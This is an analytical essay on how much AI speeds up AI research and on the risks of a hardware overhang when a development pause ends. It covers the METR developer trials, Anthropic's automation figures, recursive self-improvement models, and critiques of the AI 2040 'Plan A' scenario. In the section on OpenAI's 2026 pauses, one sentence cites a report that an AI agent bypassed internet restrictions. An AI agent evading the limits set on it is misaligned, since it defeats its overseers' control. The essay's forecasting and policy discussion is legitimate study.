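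In the scenario, the first step begins in March 2027, earlier than Kokotajlo or Lifland now expects. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) uses a similar milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median date is mid-2028, and Lifland's is mid-2030.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, published a more formal model of takeoff in 2023. He estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do a fifth of all human work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of it. In his model, AI speeds up its own development by doing part of the research and by attracting investors, whose money buys more computing power. The natural baseline for such a model is a world in which past AI progress does not speed up later progress,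 so it lacks both AI's help with research and the extra investment. Kokotajlo and Lifland's baseline removes less, because they rule out large increases in computing power both with AI and without it.

Davidson gives an example of how large the speed-up could be. Suppose 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AI can do all the research, ideas may be so much harder to find that the next doubling takes 4 million researcher-years, or 200 years for the same 20,000 people. If a company could run 100 million copies of an AI, each as productive as a person, the copies would need about two weeks.

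That would be a multiplier of 5,000, but the 200-year baseline assumes a fixed number of researchers. AI companies would probably hire more over such a long time. If the number grew by 10 percent a year, they would finish in about 32 years, and the multiplier would be 800. Both multipliers also assume that research needs only labour.

### Why twice the labour is not twice the progress

Suppose a research project takes ten days of coding and ten days of running experiments on a fixed number of chips. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the project takes 15 days instead of 20, so it goes 1.33 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the experiments would still take ten days, and the project would go only twice as fast.

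Researchers can get around part of this limit. With plenty of cheap labour, they can check every experiment for bugs before it runs, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or design a smaller one that answers the same question. Economists describe such partial substitution with a formula that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies to AI research:

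Y = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of research, K is computing power and L is labour, with all three set to 1 today. ρ is another way of writing σ, the ease of substitution in Jones and Tonetti's model. A ρ below zero puts a ceiling on the pace when computing power is fixed. The table shows results for a ρ of −0.2, which Forethought uses as an illustration, and −0.5, which Davidson used in his 2023 model. His full model is more complicated and includes growth in computing power.

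| Labour compared with today | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 100 times | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | 32 | 4 |

To double the pace, a company would need about 4.5 times as much labour if ρ is −0.2 and 5.8 times as much if it is −0.5. The two values give almost the same pace for small increases in labour, but the ceiling on the pace is eight times as high at −0.2 as at −0.5. Measurements of today's modest speed-ups are therefore little help in predicting what very capable AI could do.

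Kokotajlo and Lifland use informal polls to estimate the effect of fixed computing power. They ask what would happen if everyone at an AI company worked 30 times as fast with the same chips, which would leave each person a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work. When six AI safety researchers were asked how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power, the median answer was 60 percent of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent, because research at leading companies depends more on computing power, and then to 22 percent for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22 percent is about 7, so they estimate that research would progress about 7 times as fast. Starting from 60 percent instead of 40 would have given about 14.

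One forecast, which allows for more copies, greater skill and less diversity of thought, gives a multiplier of about 25 on the pace of AI research for AI that matches the best human researchers. The forecasters also tried multiplying together guesses about each separate benefit. This gave 417, which they set aside because it felt too high.

### A company with slower researchers

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, expects AI to be able to do all remote work in about 20 years. He doubts that AI research could get far ahead while the rest of the economy and the supply of chips grew slowly. A critic replied that technology would surely advance much more slowly if everyone's brain worked 50 times more slowly and nobody was smarter than today's median person, and asked why much faster and smarter researchers wouldn't speed it up.

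The thought experiment is supposed to isolate the effect of slower AI research, but this version slows everyone. Engineers at the chipmaker TSMC, the chip designer Nvidia and the equipment maker ASML would work more slowly too. Within a couple of years AI companies would have less computing power, and the shortage of chips would also slow progress.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* avoids this by changing only the AI company's staff. It compares three imaginary companies that each use 10 million chip-years of computing in total.

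| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Typical mix at such a company | World's best |
| AI chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one. The post's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, so it should also bring a speed-up of at least 10 times, and the post's best guess is 20. If SlowCorp would be hopeless but AutomatedCorp hardly better than NormalCorp, there would have to be a reason why extra speed stops helping just above human speed.

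The formula in the last section is one possible explanation. If ρ is −0.5, a company with a hundredth of the labour makes progress 30 times more slowly, while one with a hundred times the labour is only 3.3 times as fast. But this result comes from giving labour and computing power equal weight at today's levels. The usual justification is that companies divide their money between staff and chips until an extra dollar adds as much progress spent on either.

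The post gives three reasons to doubt that companies are at such a balance point. Companies can't hire people who think 50 times as fast, whatever salary they offer. The computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so the field has worked with very different amounts of computing power per researcher. And aliens who thought 50 times slower than us could use the same reasoning about balance to conclude that faster minds would help them little, even though we would do research much faster than they do.

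One reader objected that the growth in computing power is weaker evidence than it seems. Perhaps researchers learn mainly from experiments nearly as large as the best models, and the number of such experiments hasn't risen much because the models have grown too. Even unlimited work on GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, might not have led anyone to the methods behind today's reasoning models. The reply was that automated researchers could aim for smaller models. This might mean training with 1,000 times less computation, a loss that a little over four years of better algorithms would roughly offset.

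The thought experiment is most useful against people who are sure that faster researchers add almost nothing when computing power is fixed. It gives much weaker support for the figure of 20, which rests on intuitions about a hypothetical company. We also underrate SlowCorp if we imagine ordinary employees who have to start and finish everything within a week. A company that had always employed slow researchers would have developed methods to suit them, perhaps by running fewer and larger experiments.

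### Whose AI the baseline removes

A comparison with research "without AI" needs to specify who loses access to AI. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research everywhere, and one company makes 30 units of progress a year, 20 from its own work and 10 from ideas that others publish. If only this company loses AI, its own work falls to 10 units and it still gets 10 from others, so its progress with AI is 30 / 20 = 1.5 times as fast as without it. If all AI researchers lose AI, the company's total falls to 15 units and the ratio is 2.

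Taking AI away from chip designers as well would change little in the first year, because the chips are already in the data centres. After five years, it could matter more than taking AI away from the AI researchers.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use a baseline in which only the leading project does its research without AI. That suits a company measuring its own gain from AI, but a forecast of the whole field's progress needs a baseline in which no project uses AI.

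### Developers with and without their tools

A randomized trial can measure the baseline directly. METR, which tests AI systems, ran one in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent (METR, 2026). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, so people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

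METR (2025) warned against taking the result as evidence that AI tools are not useful in general. Experts working on familiar code have less to gain from the tools than newcomers to a project, and the tools have improved a great deal since the study.

The follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. The results point to a speed-up, but both confidence intervals include zero.

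| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

If a task takes 18 percent less time, a developer can finish about 1.2 times as many in the same period. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because a growing number of developers refuse to work without AI. Some declined to join the study, which paid $50 an hour, down from $150 earlier. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had left out some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

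For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it saves 10 of the 40 hours, or 25 percent. If she doesn't submit three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving in the study is 4 hours out of 28, or 14 percent. She will hold back more tasks as AI becomes more useful.

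Another bias could make AI look more useful than it is, because the trial takes away a tool that developers have come to rely on. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. In a world without AI coding tools, that developer would have stayed in practice and might have used other shortcuts. METR's evidence suggests that the people and tasks missing from the trial matter more for now, but the effect of lost practice could grow as fewer developers remember working without AI.

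Agents make it hard to measure how long a task takes, because developers often work on something else while an agent is running. METR is considering several other study designs. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing their own, but they would no longer be doing their usual work. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would also reduce the problem of developers choosing their tasks, but even fewer people would agree to take part.

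None of these trials measures the progress multiplier. If coding takes up half of a 20-day project and becomes 1.2 times as fast, the project takes 18.3 days, so it is only 1.09 times as fast overall.

### A share of the work is not a speed-up

AI companies can observe their own research, but much of what they publish doesn't measure how much AI speeds it up. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company released a preview of its coding tool. Code output per person is eight times its earlier level. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, compared with less than 1 percent in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings.

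The speed-up from AI depends on how much less would have been done without it, which AI's share of the work does not measure. If Claude writes 80 units of code and people write 20, the company may have produced five times what its people would have written without Claude. But if the same people would have written all 100 units without Claude, there is no extra code. They may have used the time they saved for other research, or spent it checking what Claude wrote. Some of the code may also be for things nobody would have bothered to build by hand, such as a chart that one person looks at once.

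If people would otherwise have done the 26 percent of the work that Claude now leads, supervising Claude takes them no time, and they do the rest at their usual speed, they can get through 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as much work. With fixed computing power and a ρ of −0.2, research would go about 1.16 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because supervision takes time.

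Another Anthropic test, closer to the progress multiplier, is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. One unusually good quarter wouldn't count, and neither would faster progress from buying more chips or hiring more people. Suppose progress rises from 10 units a year to 20, but would have reached 15 with the new chips and staff alone. The pace has doubled, but AI has made it only 1.33 times as fast as it would have been otherwise.

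The test also depends on which kind of progress it counts. If chips and algorithms contribute equally and only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must become three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. So a company could report a multiplier of 2 for algorithms when overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast.

Claude could come to lead all of the research without passing the test if it cost less than the people it replaced but worked no faster, or if everyone was waiting for the same experiments. The share of research it leads is still worth tracking as a measure of how much the company depends on AI and how much of the research people still direct.

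### Whether the feedback sustains itself

AI can speed up AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. If AI makes research twice as fast and that multiplier stays constant, the same progress takes half the time. Progress accelerates on its own only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

Kokotajlo and Lifland express this with a number, *r*. Each time the total amount of past research doubles, the value of AI's research labour doubles *r* times, and the next doubling of research takes twice as much work. If *r* is 2, AI labour becomes four times as valuable, so the next doubling takes half as long as the last. If *r* is 1, it takes the same time, and if *r* is 0.5, it takes about 1.4 times as long. Their two worked cases imply an *r* of about 2.3 and 4. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Davidson's best guess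 in 2022 was 2.

This simple version leaves out the limit on computing power. If extra labour can never make research more than four times as fast, as in the table for a ρ of −0.5, progress will eventually slow even with a high *r*. The outcome depends on how far AI improves before that limit starts to matter.

This subject is called *recursive self-improvement*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, works through a series of simple models of it. Two of the economists wrote an introduction, published by METR (2026), in which they complain that differing definitions of the term have caused a lot of confusion. They ask whether to expect AI capabilities, which have grown rapidly for five years, to grow even faster. A multiplier above 1 doesn't settle that, because AI assistance may already have contributed to the recent trend. If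 it made research 1.2 times as fast throughout those years and continues to do so, the trend will carry on.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback from the rest of the economy. Advances in one field of research help other fields, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough.

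Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier compares the speed of research with and without AI, given nearly the same computing power in both cases. By design, it therefore excludes the effect of AI income on research. A company could measure a modest multiplier even while income from its AI products paid for far more chips and researchers. To include that effect, the baseline would have to remove AI from the company's sales as well as its research.

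## A pause in AI development that later ends

A pause in which all the leading AI countries stop training more capable models is the closest thing to a capability freeze that anyone could choose. But such a pause would probably end, because agreements expire, governments change their minds and someone may cheat, whereas a freeze used as a baseline lasts as long as the analyst needs it to.

The effects of a pause can depend more on what follows it than on what happens during it. If developers stop for three years, they might then resume where they left off, so that every later model arrives three years late. Or they might catch up within months, and people would get much the same AI at much the same time as without a pause, but with far less time to get used to each new model.

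### How computing power accumulates

The *hardware overhang* argument against pausing is that AI development could catch up rapidly once the pause ends. Developers make AI more capable partly by training it with more computing power. If a treaty limits the size of training runs, chip designers can still improve their products, and cloud companies can still buy them to run existing models. After three years, a developer can rent far more computing power than when the pause began. If the limit then ends, the developer can use all of it in the next training run. Without the pause, the developer would have worked up to that size in several steps and released a model at each one. Takeoff therefore comes later than without the treaty, but it may be faster.

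The size of the overhang depends on what keeps growing during the pause. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of 2^(3/2), or about 2.8, over a three-year pause. A training run that costs $1 billion at the start of the pause then costs about $350 million at the end, and a developer with $1 billion can do a run 2.8 times as large.

The number of chips can grow much faster than their quality. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, a rate that would multiply it by about 11 in three years. This factor already includes better chips, so multiplying it by 2.8 would count them twice.

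A developer with enough money could also train a larger model after the pause by outbidding other users for existing chips, even if nobody made new ones during the pause. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world had the equivalent of 16 million Nvidia H100 chips in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of them.

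Research matters as much as hardware, because a limit on large training runs leaves researchers free to test ideas on small models. If better algorithms halve the cost of training a given model every year, that cost falls by a factor of 8 over three years, or 23 with the better chips. If companies also double their training budgets every year, the combined factor is 181.

A commenter on the post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* got a factor of about 32,000 for the same three years. He assumed three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, which gives 64. He multiplied that by 64 for better algorithms and by 8 for larger budgets. But Nvidia has released the graphics cards in his example about every two years, not every year, so the same fourfold gains would give a factor of 8 for chips. Most of the gap between 181 and 32,000 comes from the assumed growth rates,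 and whether that growth would continue during a pause is a separate question.

OpenAI's short pauses in 2026 give some idea of what continues during a pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. At the forecast rate, the world's AI computing power grows by about 3 percent in two weeks. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports a wider pause in late September. Within days, Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon. Chips and rival models kept improving, but pauses of a few weeks at one company are too short to test whether a long pause would lead to a jump.

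### Later arrival, faster approach

An invented example shows how the date and the speed can move in opposite directions. Let *effective computing power* be the size of the largest training run, adjusted for better algorithms. Suppose it normally doubles 2.5 times a year, with one doubling from growing budgets, one from better algorithms, and half a doubling from cheaper chips. If an important capability is ten doublings away, it arrives in four years without a pause.

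Now suppose developers pause for three years. After the restart they make normal progress and also spend six months using up whatever has accumulated.

| What grows during the pause | Capability arrives | Pace just after the restart | Time taken by the last five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No pause) | Year 4.0 | – | 2.0 years |
| Nothing | Year 7.0 | Normal | 2.0 years |
| Chips | Year 6.4 | 2.2 times normal | 2.0 years |
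| Chips and algorithms | Year 5.2 | 4.6 times normal | 1.8 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | Year 4.0 | 7 times normal | 0.7 years |

The capability never arrives earlier than it would have without the pause. In the bottom row it arrives at the same time, but the last five doublings take eight months instead of two years. That pause would leave people less time to study powerful models than they would have had without it.

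If only chips improve during the pause, the capability is delayed by more than two years, and progress just before reaching it is no faster than before the pause. This is because developers use up the overhang of better chips while their models are still far from the capability. The resulting jump in progress is dangerous only if it takes models through the dangerous range of capabilities.

A pause that starts late is more likely to cause such a jump. If the capability is only two doublings away when the pause begins, developers would reach it in about ten months without a pause. After a three-year pause in which only chips improved, they would reach it a little over four months after restarting. If budgets had grown and algorithms had improved too, they would need about six weeks. In both cases the pause delays the capability by more than two years, so whether it helps depends on what people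 can learn in that time without better models.

### What has to happen for an overhang to matter

Zach Stein-Perlman writes in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* that a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if somebody suddenly lifts or evades it and developers can then largely catch up to where they would have been.

A limit can disappear suddenly if the government fails to extend it past its expiry date, a court strikes it down, or news of a foreign breakthrough panics politicians into repealing it. Governments could reduce the danger by raising the limit a little each year. In the example above, spreading the accumulated factor of 2.8 over three years instead of six months would raise the pace after the restart by only a fifth. The overhang objection also doesn't apply to every way of slowing AI. A tax on computing power, for example, leaves no stock of cheap computing power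 for developers to use.

Stein-Perlman describes two extreme models of how developers might catch up after a pause. In one, an underlying curve of progress continues during the pause, and developers return to it as soon as they can. In the other, they resume at the old rate, so a three-year pause leaves them three years behind where they would have been. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

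AI development may not fully catch up after a pause, partly because developers learn from each training run. A team that has never trained a model even a tenth as large as its next one will probably waste some computing power on the first attempt. New models also help sustain AI progress by bringing in revenue, attracting investors and recruits, and assisting with research (the progress multiplier), and a pause interrupts all of these.

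*Against "argument from overhang risk"* develops this reply by arguing that a pause would reduce demand for everything that goes into better AI, including chip research, chip factories, engineering tools and new researchers. If the pause held back only one of these, the others could accumulate and produce a jump when it ended. But developers would have to rebuild all of them after a pause that held them all back, and some of that work has to happen in sequence, since a company can't train on a chip before someone has built the factory that makes it.

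The post also notes that many people who worry about overhangs already expect the last stage before superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, to take only a year or two. A jump makes this much worse only if developers use up the accumulated computing power within months or at most about a year, and according to the post they probably could not.

The commenters' best objection is that a politically realistic pause would be narrow. Governments might limit the largest training runs, but they probably wouldn't stop companies from running existing models, researchers from improving small ones, or Nvidia from selling chips to both. One commenter thinks such a pause would leave about 90 percent of the overhang problem in place. Smaller companies might even invest more, because limits on the leaders would give them time to catch up. So the two sides are partly talking about different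 pauses. The reply works well for a pause that stops most AI research, but much less well for one that only limits the size of training runs.

### Land speed records and warships

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher who has worked with AI Impacts, looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and concluded that they are uncommon. He found only a partial example, the land speed record, where progress was fast only briefly. Few people put much effort into breaking that record, so it is weak evidence about an industry as large as AI.

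A reader suggested a better parallel, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the great powers' fleets until the end of 1936. Shipyards built few large warships in those years, but engineers kept improving aircraft, much as chip designers might keep improving chips during a pause. After the limits ended and war came, the United States expanded its aircraft carrier fleet from about 7 to 61, by the reader's count, which treats a small escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized one.

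Heninger then examined figures for the total tonnage of several navies. They seemed to show a catch-up in the United States and perhaps Italy, but not in the other great powers. A specialist in naval history convinced him that the data were too poor to use, since some figures were wrong by a factor of ten.

Even perfect data wouldn't settle the matter, because nobody knows how many carriers the United States would have had by 1945 if the war had happened without the treaty. That is the right baseline because, as the specialist pointed out, any war with Japan would have led America to build a great many ships. Comparing the fleet before and after the treaty would count the effect of Pearl Harbor as an effect of ending the limits.

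The lack of precedents is also weak evidence, since governments have rarely paused an important technology. Still, it is some reason not to treat a sudden catch-up as the normal result of a pause.

### Who would pay for better chips

The calculation of a 2.8-fold improvement assumes that chips get better with or without further AI progress. One commenter on the overhang post defended this assumption by noting that Nvidia also makes graphics cards for video games. That argument was stronger a few years ago. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) reports that $89 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026 came from data centres. Nvidia's other products, including those for gaming, brought in about $7 billion.

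A pause wouldn't remove all $89 billion, because companies would still need chips to run existing models, and in a capability freeze more people would use those models each year. But many customers buy chips to train or serve better models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the cost of the leading AI supercomputer has doubled roughly every year, and that on this trend the leading machine in June 2030 would cost $200 billion. No company would spend that much on a machine for training models the law forbids unless it expected the law to change.

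The next table compares spending scenarios for a three-year pause. It assumes that the world's AI computing power grew 2.25-fold in the year before the pause and that no chips wear out. In the first three rows, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years.

| Yearly spending on AI chips during the pause | World stock after three years (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| The stock keeps growing 2.25-fold a year | 11.4 |
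| Spending stays at last year's level | 4.5 |
| Spending falls by half | 2.7 |
| Spending falls by half, and chips improve half as fast | 2.2 |

So lower spending can remove most, but not all, of the growth in the stock. Even in the bottom row, developers have twice as much computing power at the restart as when they stopped. Assuming that hardware would stand still during a pause is therefore no better than assuming that the chip boom would continue at full speed, which isn't cotenable with a freeze on AI.

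Investment might fall little in the first year or two of a pause, because chipmakers and cloud companies would still complete the contracts they had signed and the buildings they had started. It would fall further if the pause continued. A return to the boom would also take time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time a project takes. If developers had stopped preparing larger projects during the pause, they would face much of that wait after it ended.

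Expectations about when a pause will end may matter most. If companies know that it will end in exactly three years, they have a reason to build data centres early so that they are ready, whereas investors who do not know whether it will ever end will want other uses for their money. A fixed end date might make a pause easier to accept, but it could therefore create a larger overhang than an indefinite pause would.

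### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is a detailed scenario in which AI development is deliberately slowed. In its main story, Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast, and puts the chance that something like it happens at 5 to 20 percent. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo discusses how the plan would work.

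The two governments begin by declaring where their AI chips are and pausing all new training. They then let companies resume in data centres that both sides can inspect. Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two countries let AI improve up to a limit, which they raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI that matches the best human experts. They use enormous numbers of these systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe before anyone builds it.

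Life during this slowdown would change faster than in any period so far. World output grows by about 85 percent between 2032 and 2033, and countries agree not to let their economies more than double in a year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work. According to a footnote in the scenario, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70 percent a year.

Plan A is therefore a baseline of slower AI development and a poor substitute for a freeze. By 2040, it makes the world about 150 times richer than the earlier baseline of 3 percent growth a year does. Someone who used Plan A as the "no further AI" world would include almost all of that automation in the baseline and measure only the effect of getting superintelligence in 2030 instead of 2040. Kokotajlo himself distinguishes Plan A from a freeze. He expects even AI frozen at its present level to change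 the world about as much as the internet did, over 20 years.

The scenario's growth figures depend on AI and robots replacing nearly all workers (see the rates of automated industrial growth above). Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger sympathetic to the plan, collects many objections to it in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) and finds its economic projections too optimistic, though not crazy. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan before publication, doubts that AI would spread through the economy so quickly. Mowshowitz thinks the recommendations would still hold if growth were slower. Slower growth would make one part of the plan safer, because less computing power would build up before the restriction ended.

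### Why not simply stop?

The AI Futures Project considered a complete halt, which it calls Plan S. In passages quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the group expresses sympathy for the plan but thinks that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse into another race within about a decade. Alexander points to arms treaties, noting that the START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely two years.

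Improving hardware also makes a long halt harder to enforce. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a cluster that costs $1 billion today would cost about $31 million in ten years and $1 million in twenty. Inspectors can find a very large data centre, but they can't check every university building that might hold a small cluster. The plan estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using only those would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

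These reasons to use the time well and then move on depend on what a pause can accomplish. Maxwell Tabarrok, one of the critics Mowshowitz quotes, asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making the much stronger models of 2026 safe. The plan's defenders answer that the pause would come only after AI has reached the level of top experts, when there is far more to study and more help available. That answer is reasonable, but it puts the pause just before the most dangerous step, where a jump does the most harm.

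### When a larger economy restarts the race

Tom Davidson describes the danger in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Plan A holds back software while letting hardware grow. Under the plan, the world's computing power increases about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, because the chips run both the experiments and the AI researchers.

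| | Computing power | Speed of an intelligence explosion | If it would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year pause, only price-performance grows | 2.8 times | 2 times | 6 months |
| Three-year pause, chip boom continues | 11 times | 5.5 times | 2 months |
| Plan A fails in 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 2 weeks |
| Plan A fails in 2040 | 10,000 times | about 600 times | less than a day |

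The first two rows show the same rule applied to the pauses above. An ordinary pause creates a moderate overhang, and Plan A creates an enormous one because the economy keeps building chips with the help of expert-level AI.

The speed in the bottom row is hard to believe. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's post objects that some experiments take a week no matter how many chips a company has, and each may depend on the result of the last. Suppose researchers would spend four weeks of that year waiting for such experiments. If everything else went 600 times as fast, the explosion would still take a little over four weeks, or about 13 times as fast overall. Even a month would leave governments almost no time to react.

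If the deal breaks down, the plan is to destroy the new computing power. America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could reach the other's without starting a war. American chips would also stop working unless China kept sending them an encrypted message, and Chinese chips would depend on America in the same way. If one side cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centres, and the world would return to roughly the computing power it had before the deal.

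If the data centres were destroyed, the industry that built them would remain. The plan has the world's computing power growing by about 60 percent a year in the late 2030s. On these figures, factories in 2039 would make about ten times the world's entire 2030 stock every day. If the factories survived, they could replace the pre-deal stock within hours, although the chips would still need buildings and electricity. Robots could rebuild any factories that were destroyed. Davidson concludes that the two countries would have to be ready to destroy each other's chip factories and robots as well, which by then would be most of the physical economy.

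He doubts that a government would attack a cheater if it knew it would lose its own data centres in return. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation makes each side hold back, but here the victim of cheating has to attack despite that fear. Its citizens would feel the loss at once, while the danger from the other side's AI might still be disputed. A few days of hesitation could be enough for the cheater to succeed. Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, finds no procedure in the scenario for settling smaller disagreements between the governments before they reach that point.

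How much harm the overhang does also depends on what would happen without Plan A. In Davidson's first case, an unrestricted race would have a 99 percent chance of causing human extinction, so making a later race faster could hardly make things worse. In the second, a shortage of computing power would have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 percent. Building 10,000 times as much computing power could then make possible the explosion that the plan is meant to prevent. People who agree on every detail of the plan can therefore disagree about whether it reduces risk, because they expect different outcomes without it.

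Some critics think the whole plan is unnecessary. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario implausible because he doesn't believe that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that diminishing returns make a software-driven intelligence explosion unlikely, and he calls the proposed controls on computing a recipe for authoritarianism. If they are right about the technology, the world without Plan A is much safer than the plan assumes, and the controls would have serious drawbacks and little benefit.

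### Holding back chips instead of software

Governments could reduce the overhang by doing the reverse of Plan A, stopping the construction of data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly on existing chips. Davidson leans towards starting this way. In the discussion of the scenario's announcement, a contributor to the scenario argues that heavy restrictions on the supply of chips could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, even if research on algorithms continued.

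This has drawbacks too. Larger models that reason in readable text may be easier to supervise than small, efficient ones that reason in a form people can't read. New algorithms are also easier to steal than chips, so a secret project could benefit from everyone else's progress. Another participant makes a similar complaint about Plan A, which requires companies to publish their research. If someone discovers a method that needs very little computing power, inspecting large data centres will no longer prevent superintelligence. The plan lets governments ban the use of dangerous algorithms, but a banned algorithm that has been published still creates an overhang, because a cheater could adopt it at once.

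Davidson favours restricting chips first mainly because that choice is easier to reverse. If software progress proves too dangerous, governments can halt it and allow more data centres, although building them will take a while. If they allow the data centres first and then find that inspections don't work, they have to persuade the owners to destroy them.
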